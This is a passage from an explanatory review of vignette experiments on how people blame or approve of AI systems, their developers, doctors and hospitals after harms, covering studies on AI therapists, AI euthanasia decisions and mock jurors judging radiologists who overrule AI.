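In both experiments, participants assigned more fault to the AI when it had a personality. The effects were small to moderate, about 0.37 standard deviations in the first experiment (calculated from the reported means) and 0.35 in the second. Some of this effect may have little to do with perceiving a mind, because participants who read that Tony makes intentional decisions had learned a new fact about the story, and intentional wrongdoing normally deserves more blame.

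The evidence for scapegoating is much weaker. When participants could blame each party as much as they liked, they gave the programmer, the company and the government slightly higher ratings if the AI had a personality, but none of these differences was significant. Human blame fell only when the answers had to add up to 100%, so that any extra points for the AI had to come from someone else. That format can show only which parties lose points to the AI.

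In the second experiment, the company was blamed less, by 6.3 points (0.34 standard deviations). Joo suggests that a company's structure is less transparent than a programmer's role, which makes the company's part in the harm easier to overlook. But the result barely passed the significance threshold (p = 0.045), and only in a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. A standard two-tailed test gives about 0.09. Joo had also predicted that some human party would be blamed less, without specifying which, and tested four, so one such result is not very surprising. The increase in blame for the AI in this experiment (p = 0.04) also depends on a one-tailed test, but the other two studies support it.

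The AI management team most resembles the leaders at Stanford, since its members shared the final decision with an algorithm. Its share of the blame hardly changed when the AI had a personality. Joo's data therefore give little reason to expect that administrators who talk about an algorithm as if it had a mind would be blamed less for approving its results. Joo also advises caution about the scapegoating findings, because they depend on how participants recorded blame, and notes that the company always received more blame than the AI.

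### An AI therapist and a human therapist

Joo's stories compare one AI with another, so they cannot show how blame changes when a machine does a job that a person could have done. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) tested this in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, using a mental health care story and 298 participants. In the story, a clinician called Carol recommends a support service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later.

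In one version, the service is BeBetter, a virtual assistant from a company whose founder and chief AI officer is Alex. In the other, it is a helpline where a man called Ben answers the phone, and Alex is the founder and lead trainer. The researchers also varied how much empathy the therapist showed. At the high level, the therapist calms the patient and guides her through breathing exercises. At the medium level, the therapist follows a script without responding to what she says, and at the low level the therapist does not act caringly. Participants rated the therapist, Alex and Carol from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the outcome, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it.

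Participants blamed BeBetter and Ben to a similar degree at every level of empathy. When empathy was low, they blamed Ben significantly more than Alex or Carol, but the blame they assigned to BeBetter, Alex and Carol did not differ significantly at any level. They rated Ben as more of a cause than Alex when empathy was medium or low, and their causation ratings for BeBetter and its developer never differed significantly.

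Participants blamed the three parties more, on average, when the therapist was an AI than when the therapist was human. They blamed the two therapists about equally, so the additional blame must have gone mainly to the developer and the clinician. If machines drew blame away from humans, these two should have received less. The German respondents who judged Maria's missed tumour also held an AI's developers more responsible than a human colleague's instructors.

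The uncaring human in fact shielded his trainer from blame more than the uncaring software shielded its developer. When Ben treated the patient coldly, participants blamed him and were fairly lenient with the man who had trained him. When BeBetter did the same, they blamed its developer about as much as the software. This makes sense if people think an employee can ignore good training but software behaves as its developer built it. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives". Another thought Carol should have researched BeBetter before recommending it.

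The ratings of foresight support this explanation. When empathy was medium or low, participants thought BeBetter was less able to foresee the outcome than either Ben or its developer, Alex. They may have blamed BeBetter for what it did and Alex for what he should have anticipated. Another interpretation, from Qiao and colleagues, is that people may be biased against AI and hold it accountable even when they think it knew too little to expect the harm.

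Participants' comments suggest a disagreement that the average doesn't show. One wrote that BeBetter is a computer program without emotions and "cannot carry ANY culpability". Another thought that the assistant should have recognised how serious the crisis was and used more soothing language. The second participant described BeBetter much like a negligent employee, but may only have meant that a well-designed assistant would have responded differently.

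These results limit the scapegoating claim but do not refute it. About 50 people read each version, so if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the two therapists at one level of empathy is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The study could therefore have missed a moderate difference in blame. Alex's role also differed between versions, since Alex designed the AI therapist but trained the human one. Designing a product gives more control over its behaviour than training a person does, so part of the extra blame may reflect what Alex did rather than the presence of an AI.

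Qiao and colleagues did not vary how human BeBetter seemed or measure how much of a mind participants saw in it. Joo's experiments suggest that if a company gave its chatbot a name like Ben, a voice and a life story, people would blame the chatbot more after a harmful conversation, but they give little reason to think that people would blame the company less.

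## Judging an AI and a doctor who decide about life support

Deciding whether to switch off the ventilator of a patient who has been in a coma for years involves a moral question as well as factual ones, unlike deciding whether Maria had a tumour. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) compared how people judge the life-support decision when a doctor makes it and when an AI does. They report the results in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*.

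Most participants read about Andy, who has spent five years in a coma after a traffic accident. The story takes place in 2051, when machine learning has made medical forecasts accurate. A senior physician or an advanced AI reviews Andy's data and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. His ventilator is then turned off in some versions and left on in others.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with six statements, including that the physician who carried out the decision "did what was right" and that carrying out such a decision is morally wrong. The researchers reversed the ratings for the negative statements and averaged all six into a score for moral approval, which is a different measure from blame.

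People might approve less of an AI's decision than a doctor's for two reasons. They may think a machine is not entitled to make such a choice, however well it would choose, or they may doubt its skill. Skill matters even here because the prognosis is a factual claim that could be wrong, and Andy might wake up.

### Withdrawing and continuing life support

The table shows how much more participants approved when humans decided than when machines did. For teams, it compares two humans with two machines.

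| Decision | Human advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal by one doctor, English speakers (Study 1a) | 0.76 |
| Withdrawal by one doctor, Czech speakers (Study 1b) | 0.52 |
| Withdrawal by a team, Finnish speakers (Study 2a) | 0.81 |
| Withdrawal by a team, English speakers (Study 2b) | 1.04 |
| Withdrawal by a team, English speakers (Study 3) | 0.63 |
| Continuing life support (Studies 1a, 1b and 3) | no significant difference |
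| Withdrawal at a conscious patient's request (Study 4) | 0.29, not significant |
| Withdrawal by a highly competent doctor (Study 5) | 0.15, not significant |
| Continuing life support, highly competent doctor (Study 5) | 0.47 |

When the researchers pooled the experiments that included human doctors, participants approved of ending a patient's life more if no AI took part, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance but call the results exploratory because none of the hypotheses held consistently.

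In Study 1a, 628 people judged a single human or robot doctor who made both the prognosis and the decision. Study 1b repeated this with 301 Czech volunteers, some of them recruited at science fiction conventions. In both studies, participants approved more of the human doctor than the robot for turning the ventilator off, but their approval did not differ significantly when the doctor kept Andy alive.

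Participants generally preferred withdrawing life support, which the researchers had not expected, but this preference applied almost entirely to the human doctor. The differences reported for Study 1a imply that a human gained about 0.86 points by withdrawing life support rather than continuing it, while a robot gained only about 0.1. On average, participants did not think the robot should have kept Andy alive, but they gave it hardly any credit for the choice they preferred from a human.

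The next experiments divided the work between a recommender and a decision-maker, who had to re-evaluate the recommendation. Approval of withdrawal was highest when a senior physician advised a junior one, lower when an AI advised the junior physician, and lowest when an AI advised a robot. The reported comparisons imply that replacing only the recommender with an AI lowered approval by about 0.3 points in the Finnish sample and 0.5 in the English-speaking one. Also replacing the junior physician with a robot lowered it by roughly another 0.5 in each.

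Study 3, with 1,154 participants, added a senior physician who advises a robot, and each participant judged both withdrawing and continuing life support. Approval of withdrawal again fell as machines took on more of the work, while approval of keeping Andy alive showed no such trend. But Study 3 is weaker evidence than Study 1a that the difference between human and machine decision-makers disappears when life support continues. Across both endings, participants preferred a human decision-maker. This preference was stronger for withdrawal, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

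An AI adviser therefore lowered approval even though a human had the final say. This seems to conflict with an experiment in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). Participants read about Jason, a child who was hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with advice from a computer called HealthComp, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

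The results are compatible because HealthComp adds to what the doctor knows, whereas the AI in Andy's story replaces a senior colleague. People may welcome advice from a machine but still want a second doctor involved.

### When the patient asks to die

Passive euthanasia means withholding or withdrawing life support, and active euthanasia means causing death directly, for example with a lethal drug. Andy is unconscious and cannot ask for either. In Study 4, 830 people read about a terminally ill patient who is conscious, feels that he is suffocating, and repeatedly tells his doctor that he does not want to suffer any more. The doctor is either a human, Roger, or a robot, Roger-X. Depending on the version, the doctor withholds a respirator, removes one, gives pain relief that also kills the patient, or sedates him deeply to end his life.

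Participants approved significantly more of the human doctor than of the robot when the patient died by sedation, and also when the doctor withheld treatment or gave the dangerous pain relief. The difference lost significance only when the doctor removed the respirator, which is usually defined as passive euthanasia. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the difference disappeared in active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection or the removal of a respirator at the patient's demand. A University of Turku press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* (2025), also gives lethal injection as an example.

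Even that exception is uncertain, because Study 4 does not show that a patient's request closes the gap between human and robot, though it may narrow it. The human still scored 0.29 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be as large as the one in the Czech sample. In their first analysis, the researchers also found no significant evidence that the gap varied between the four procedures. They then dropped one of the six statements because its ratings were anomalous, and compared human and robot within each procedure.

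Laakasuo nevertheless concludes in the press release that patient autonomy is key to the use of AI in healthcare. An earlier experiment on forced medication by some of the same researchers fits this view. Participants approved equally of a human nurse who forcibly medicated a patient and one who respected the patient's refusal, but they tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. On this view, people object to a robot turning off Andy's ventilator because he has not consented.

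The patient in Study 4 had asked for help, so a robot that did not start the respirator was acting on his wishes. Participants still approved of it less than of a human who did the same, which means autonomy cannot be the whole explanation.

### Incompetence and limited explainability

Study 5 tested whether people approve less of the AI because they think it is less competent. The 1,089 participants read about a doctor called John or a robot called John-Med. In one version, the doctor or robot worked with great precision and colleagues praised its abilities. In the other, it made constant mistakes and colleagues thought it was unfit for the job. Each participant judged both endings.

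When the doctor was highly competent, the human's advantage over the AI for withdrawing life support shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer significant. The advantage remained when the doctor was incompetent. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that perceived incompetence partly explains the gap.

But among competent doctors, there was a gap of 0.47 points between the human and the robot when the doctor kept Andy alive. Averaged over the two endings, the competent human was still about 0.31 points ahead of the competent robot, compared with about 0.38 in Study 1a, where the story didn't include the doctor's record. Study 5 also found no significant evidence that the human's average advantage depended on competence. Describing the robot as competent therefore seems to have changed which of its decisions people accepted more than it changed how much they preferred a human.

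It is unclear why a competent robot would lose approval for keeping a patient alive. The robot may seem inconsistent if it keeps Andy alive just after concluding that he will probably never wake up. People may forgive a human doctor for hoping against the evidence, but Study 5 did not test this.

The researchers do not estimate how much of the gap incompetence explains. Study 5 could not have provided a clean estimate because every version included a description of competence, so it did not show how skilled people assume a robot to be without one. The description may also have affected the robot's perceived standing as well as its perceived skill, since readers told that colleagues praise a robot may infer that the hospital has accepted it as a decision-maker.

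In Study 6, which tested explainability, all 1,097 participants judged a competent AI that withdrew life support. Depending on the participant, the AI said its method was either easy to explain (for example, a decision tree) or hard to explain (for example, a deep neural network). It also claimed a past accuracy that varied at random between 77% and 97%.

An explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in it. The effect was this small even though participants noticed the difference, rating the explainable methods at 79 for explainability on average and the others at 48. Accuracy also mattered slightly, and about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy made up for an unexplainable method.

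Study 6 had no human doctor, so it cannot show how much of the human advantage comes from AI's limited explainability. As a rough comparison, the 0.21-point effect is a little over a quarter of the 0.76-point gap in Study 1a. An effect of that size would leave most of the gap even if people saw every doctor as explainable and every AI as opaque.

### Whether people doubt the machine's standing or its skill

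Bigman and Gray asked more directly about the standing to decide. Their participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for the doctor or HealthComp to decide about Jason's operation, whether that decider should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. When the operation killed Jason, the doctor scored 2.81 and HealthComp 1.91. When it cured him, the doctor scored 3.43 and HealthComp 2.71.

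People objected to the computer deciding even when they knew its decision had turned out well. Doubts about its skill do not easily explain this, although participants could have attributed the good outcome to luck.

In another experiment, participants chose between the doctor and the computer after reading how often each one's decisions had good outcomes. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Most participants were therefore willing to let a computer make such a decision, but not if it was only as good as the doctor.

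When participants rated only one decider instead of choosing between two, however, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. A doctor with a 75% success rate scored 2.94, and a computer with a 95% rate scored 2.63. All of these participants had read that doctors have an average success rate of 75%, so they could tell when the computer was better than a typical doctor. People may give that advantage much weight only when they have to choose between a doctor and a computer.

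Laakasuo and colleagues argue that if people rejected machines as decision-makers, they should approve less of everything a machine decides. But leaving a ventilator running may require no special authority. A hospital visitor, for example, is allowed to leave it on but not to switch it off. People who deny the AI's standing could therefore object only when it withdraws life support, so the contrast between withdrawing and continuing may not rule out the standing explanation.

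Doubts about skill would produce the same pattern. A reviewer suggested to the researchers that wrongly turning off the ventilator of someone who would have woken up is worse than wrongly keeping it on. The less people trust the prognosis, the more reason they have to favor keeping the ventilator on. The clearest result in the experiments therefore fits both explanations.

Other results favour one explanation or the other. People approved less when an AI advised a human doctor, which points to skill, because the human still made the decision and only the initial assessment came from a machine. The gap that remained when a dying patient asked for help points to something else, since a forecast about recovery matters much less in that case. The forced-medication experiment also points away from skill, as people were less tolerant of the robot even when the researchers described it as highly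 competent. Skill may still matter when a patient asks to die, though, because the doctor must judge whether the patient means it, and people may doubt that a machine can.

On balance, the data favour a mixture of two explanations: doubts about the AI's skill and its lack of standing to decide. Doubts about skill probably explain much of the gap between judgments of the AI and the doctor over withdrawing life support, but not the general preference for a human. Most people seem to think a machine's lack of standing counts against letting it decide, but can be outweighed by a large enough advantage in skill.

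The experiments cannot fully separate the belief that a machine will decide badly from the belief that it has no right to decide, partly because deciding whether a life should end takes moral skill as well as accurate forecasts. Bigman and Gray found that the perception that machines think and feel less than humans partly explained why people objected to machines making the decision. Someone who believes that a computer cannot grasp what a death means to a family may draw either conclusion, or both.

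People may also expect a machine to have different values. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies, with 2,604 participants, on AI systems that give moral advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser. They may have accepted that the AI reasons well but doubted that it would weigh moral considerations as they do.

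Patients' requests for a human decision-maker are ambiguous in the same way. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient and family advisory councils rated letting AI make treatment decisions autonomously at 1.38 out of 5 on average. A patient could give a low rating because today's systems make mistakes, and raise it when those systems improve, or because they believe no machine should ever make such decisions.

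Lower approval also does not show whether people regard the AI as a moral agent. People who think Andy's robot doctor did wrong may blame the robot, but those who think a machine should never switch off a ventilator have at least as much reason to blame the hospital for allowing it.

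## Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

In the life-support stories, people mostly preferred a human decision-maker. But a human can overrule an AI that was right, and jurors may then have to decide whether this was negligent. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues presented such cases to American adults in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

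The participants read about a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes two cases. In one, read by 652 mock jurors, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, read by 682, the radiologist missed cancer in a patient's chest, and the delay in treatment led to the patient's death.

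In both cases, the patient or the family sued. Participants answered a single question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Anyone who answered "no" sided with the plaintiff.

Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each:

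| Version | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Each version had about 130 readers, so the difference between two of these shares is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

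Most participants found against the radiologist even when the story had no AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says such cases are hard to defend because even jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and they struggle to excuse a trained professional for missing it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

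When the AI had found the bleed, the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was 6 points lower than without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The cancer case followed the same pattern.

The first effect, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty", may come from the information in the flag rather than from a prejudice in favour of machines. The flag gave the radiologist a warning that was missing from the version without AI, and ignoring a warning is a normal reason to find someone careless. It also showed that the bleed was detectable. The experiment had no version in which a human colleague gave the warning, so it can't show whether an AI's warning counts for more than a person's. The German respondents who judged Maria's missed tumour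 gave no sign that it does, since they held her physician almost equally responsible for overruling a correct AI and for following a mistaken one.

The American mock jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI than on one who had agreed with a mistaken one. This is consistent with the German ratings, because the jurors were judging carelessness and the German participants were rating responsibility. A doctor can be fully responsible for both decisions, because both were the doctor's to make, and still have been more careless in one of them.

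### What an error rate tells a juror

The false discovery rate is the share of scans flagged by the AI that don't show the abnormality. If this rate is 50%, 50 of every 100 scans flagged for a bleed don't show one. The false omission rate is the share of scans cleared by the AI that do show the abnormality. If this rate is 1%, one of every 100 cleared scans shows a bleed.

A single system can have both rates. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and flags 100 of them, of which 50 show a bleed. It clears the other 900, of which 9 show a bleed. The AI is right about 941 of the 1,000 scans, although half of its alarms are false. Bleeds are uncommon in this group, so wrongly flagging a small fraction of the scans without a bleed produces as many false alarms as correct ones.

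In the bleed case, disclosing the false discovery rate lowered the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 percentage points, and disclosing the false omission rate lowered it by 16. In the cancer case, the reductions were about 6 and 7 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that participants may have viewed the severity of the two outcomes differently.

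Bernstein's explanation, in the article from Brown University, is that people tend to think of AI as magic that "gets everything perfect". Jurors who believe this will think the radiologist ignored a near certainty. If they know that half the alarms are false, they will realise that dismissing alarms is an ordinary part of a radiologist's work. Everyone in the courtroom knows this alarm was correct, but the radiologist did not know that at the time, and knowing the error rate helps jurors imagine the decision from the radiologist's position.

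However, the same figure could help the plaintiff. In the example above, 59 of the 1,000 scans (about 6%) show a bleed, but the chance rises to 50% once the AI has flagged a scan. That gives a radiologist who knows the figure a strong reason to look very carefully, especially if the next step is a drug that makes bleeding worse. A competent lawyer for the patient would point this out, but participants had only the figure, so the 24-point reduction may be larger than a defendant could expect in court.

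The false omission rate probably works differently, because participants who learned it already knew that the AI had missed the abnormality. A rate of 1% means that such misses are rare, which suggests that this one was hard to see. Bernstein and his colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that reminding jurors of the AI's imperfection makes them more forgiving of the radiologist's. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by disclosing a false omission rate of, say, 20%. The radiologist should still benefit if a reminder of imperfection is enough, but the higher rate should help less if jurors infer from the rate that the bleed was hard to see.

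In a real case, the rates would depend on the system and on how common the disease is among the patients it examines. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers using AI to clear screening mammograms without a radiologist. Among 85,220 mammograms that the AI would have cleared, 223 showed a cancer, a false omission rate of about 0.26%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those 223. That number may be more useful to a juror than the false omission rate, because the legal question is what other radiologists would have done.

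### Reading the scan twice

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's workflow also affects the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario. A 50-year-old arrives at the emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a drug that can worsen bleeding, the treating physician needs a scan to rule out a brain bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes there is no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

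The 282 participants first learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again after seeing its result, and reached the same conclusion both times.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the plaintiff after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53%) after a double read. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

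Participants were about 1.4 times as likely to find against the radiologist after a single read as after a double read. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes them as "almost 50% more likely", but the counts give 41%. The odds of a verdict for the plaintiff were 106 to 36 (2.94) after a single read and 74 to 66 (1.12) after a double read. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.6 (2.7 if calculated from the rounded percentages), which sounds more dramatic but does not mean that such a verdict was 2.6 times as likely.

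The single-read result is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey also compares the double-read result with the 56.3% who sided with the plaintiff when there was no AI. A second read may therefore remove almost all of the AI penalty. But this comparison uses people from separate experiments, and the second experiment had no version without AI to confirm it.

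The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, so Carey's suggestion that mock jurors punished a doctor who seemed to rubber-stamp it cannot be right. More likely, participants took the second read as evidence of care. A radiologist who forms an opinion and then looks again after a warning seems more thorough, and a bleed missed twice may seem harder to find. One could also argue that missing it twice, the second time after a warning, is worse. Penn State notes that the study did not explore participants' reasons.

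In the double-read version, the radiologist also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. According to the preprint, this alone may have made the difference. A third version, with two reads after the flag, would help separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion before the AI's input.

Ben Strong, the chief medical officer of vRad, a company that reads scans for other providers, told Carey that its AI checks a scan only after the radiologist has signed the report, to avoid biasing the radiologist. If the AI's result differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and may send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report.

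Double reading takes longer, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. The experiment could not show whether double reading catches more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Bernstein and his colleagues expect that a first read without AI would reduce automation bias and improve accuracy. If accuracy did not improve, the second read would mainly make it harder for an injured patient to win a lawsuit.

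### An earlier experiment on treatment advice

The idea that jurors might punish doctors for rejecting an AI predates these experiments. Legal scholars had warned of the opposite, that doctors would avoid useful AI advice because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 with 2,000 American adults.

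In the study's scenario, a system called Oncology-AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. About a third of those who finished the survey failed its comprehension questions, which left 1,356 participants.

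In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans in 2023, and with 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
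|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a physician scored 1.22 points higher for giving the dose the AI had advised, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. A physician who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than one who didn't, with or without the AI's support. Participants therefore gave the AI's advice more weight than standard care, contrary to the legal scholars' fear. Tobia and colleagues concluded that the law might even encourage doctors to follow such advice.

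In 2023, the AI's support raised Americans' ratings by only 0.42 points and standard care by only 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the original findings, but they reproduced only the order of the four ratings, not their size, and the AI's effect was about a third as large. Americans may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, but the surveys also differed in how they recruited people and worded the question, so the cause is unclear. German adults gave standard care slightly more weight than the AI's advice. The German physicians were the most lenient group and rated both ways of following the AI almost equally.

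Neither study included a condition without AI, so they could show that following the AI looks more reasonable than rejecting it, but not whether following it protects the doctor or rejecting it exposes the doctor to more risk. In the first radiology experiment, agreeing with the AI made little difference compared with having no AI, while disagreeing hurt the radiologist's case considerably. If the same holds for treatment, a doctor gains little legal protection from following bad AI advice and is worse off for having rejected good advice.

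### The incentive to defer

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, fears that such judgments will discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in the Penn State article. A radiologist who doubts an alarm may report an abnormality anyway, putting the patient through the worry, discomfort and cost of further tests. With a false discovery rate of 50%, a radiologist who accepted every alarm would send 50 of every 100 flagged patients for unnecessary tests.

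This defensive deference differs from automation bias because a defensive radiologist may check the AI's output, believe it is wrong and still accept it for fear of a lawsuit. Training radiologists to notice the AI's mistakes would not help with that.

The radiology experiments establish only half of this incentive, because they show how mock jurors judge a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alarm, but not one who wrongly accepts it. In the stroke case, accepting a false alarm could also do serious harm, because the patient might not receive a drug that could have limited the brain damage. Mock jurors might judge that mistake just as harshly. The chemotherapy studies suggest they would not, since Americans rated following bad AI advice as more reasonable than rejecting good advice, but that finding may not carry over from wrong doses to false alarms.

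Disclosing error rates could weaken radiologists' incentive to defer to an AI's alarms but strengthen their incentive to defer when it clears a scan. Fewer jurors found against a radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm when they knew that half the alarms were false. But the lowest share in the bleed case, 34%, was for a radiologist who had agreed with an AI that jurors knew rarely misses a bleed. Without any AI, 56.3% found against the radiologist. If courts routinely heard the false omission rate, a radiologist with a faint suspicion about a scan that the AI had cleared would have a legal reason to ignore that suspicion.

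All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying on AI without thinking critically could be negligent. One was also concerned about how documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability. Several said that they protect themselves by following institutional guidelines or asking colleagues, as doctors did before AI. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) reports that physicians wanted an AI tool to connect them with other physicians who were not using it, because they thought this would protect them against errors and liability.

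A saved record of the AI's result makes it riskier for a radiologist to disagree with it, since a patient's lawyer can find the record. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment that could test whether such records matter. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, including three times with fake AI results that were wrong for 12 of the images. In one condition, the researchers told them that the results would not be saved. Bernstein told AJMC that his group's work shows that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists to misread images they had read correctly without it.

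Fear of disagreeing with an AI may also fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports on radiologists in the British National Health Service who used an AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Some were wary of disagreeing with it at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and decided that liability was no more of a problem than before. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history and had earlier images, while the software had only a single X-ray. Their impressions don't show how a court would treat them. American radiologists may also have more to fear from juries, which rarely hear negligence claims in Britain.

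### From a mock verdict to a real one

The participants in the radiology experiments each answered privately after reading a short story, whereas real jurors deliberate. If twelve people from the bleed experiment formed a jury, about nine on average would start out against a radiologist who had dismissed a correct alarm, compared with about seven if there had been no AI. The experiments cannot show whether discussion is more likely to turn that majority of nine into a unanimous verdict or to let one juror persuade the others that an alarm is easy to believe once everyone knows it was right.

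The participants also heard no expert witnesses. As laypeople judging whether the radiologist had shown ordinary skill, they may have used the AI's finding in place of expert evidence that the bleed was visible. In a trial, the patient's expert would testify that it was visible whether or not an AI had been used, and the defence's expert might testify that many good radiologists would have missed it. Jurors would then learn less from the AI's finding, and its effect might be smaller. However, Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors may tend to side with experts who favour AI, which could make the effect larger.

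Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, but each side decides what to offer or accept partly by guessing what a jury would do. According to Carey, Strong's research suggests that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim every seven years. Even so, Tacconelli and colleagues note that there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study directly. Berlin's older figures suggest that lawsuits have followed new imaging technology more and more quickly. In Cook County, Illinois, the first ultrasound lawsuit came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, while the first over magnetic resonance imaging came after only four.

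Finally, the radiology participants could find only for or against the radiologist, and could not assign part of the fault to the hospital, the company that made the AI or the AI itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* asked 199 American mock jurors to consider cases involving generative AI, none of them about radiology, and divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the organisation that had deployed it and the AI. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The AI's share often went to the victim and the user, who in a radiology case would be the patient and the radiologist.

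## How the public blames hospitals for diagnoses missed with AI

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public only about the hospital, whereas the mock jurors judged only the radiologist. An adverse event is an unintended injury caused by a patient's care rather than by the disease. People's reactions to one can cost a hospital money. Americans file about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year, with total payouts of $4 billion, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim works.

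In the first of two experiments, 299 people read about a diagnosis missed during an endoscopy, an examination with a camera inside the body. AI alone, a physician working with AI, or a physician alone had missed it, depending on the version. Participants rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to file a complaint and to take legal action.

Participants held the hospital most responsible when AI alone missed the diagnosis (an average rating of 5.80), less responsible when a physician and an AI missed it (5.10), and least responsible when a physician alone did (4.67). The likelihood of a complaint followed the same order (5.88, 5.11 and 4.57), as did the likelihood of legal action (5.46, 4.82 and 4.23). The hospital's responsibility rating was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for AI alone than for a physician alone, which is a fairly large difference for a vignette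 experiment.

The evidence that AI harms the hospital's standing even when a physician takes part is weaker. The hospital did worse on all three ratings when a physician worked with AI than when a physician worked alone, but these differences were barely significant (p-values between 0.038 and 0.046). The three results also don't confirm each other independently, because holding the hospital responsible was correlated with intending to complain (0.73), which was correlated with intending to sue (0.87).

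Choi and colleagues also report that the results were consistent across countries. But 282 of the 299 participants were in the United Kingdom, and the other 17 are too few to reveal a difference.

### Five workflows and one missed pneumonia

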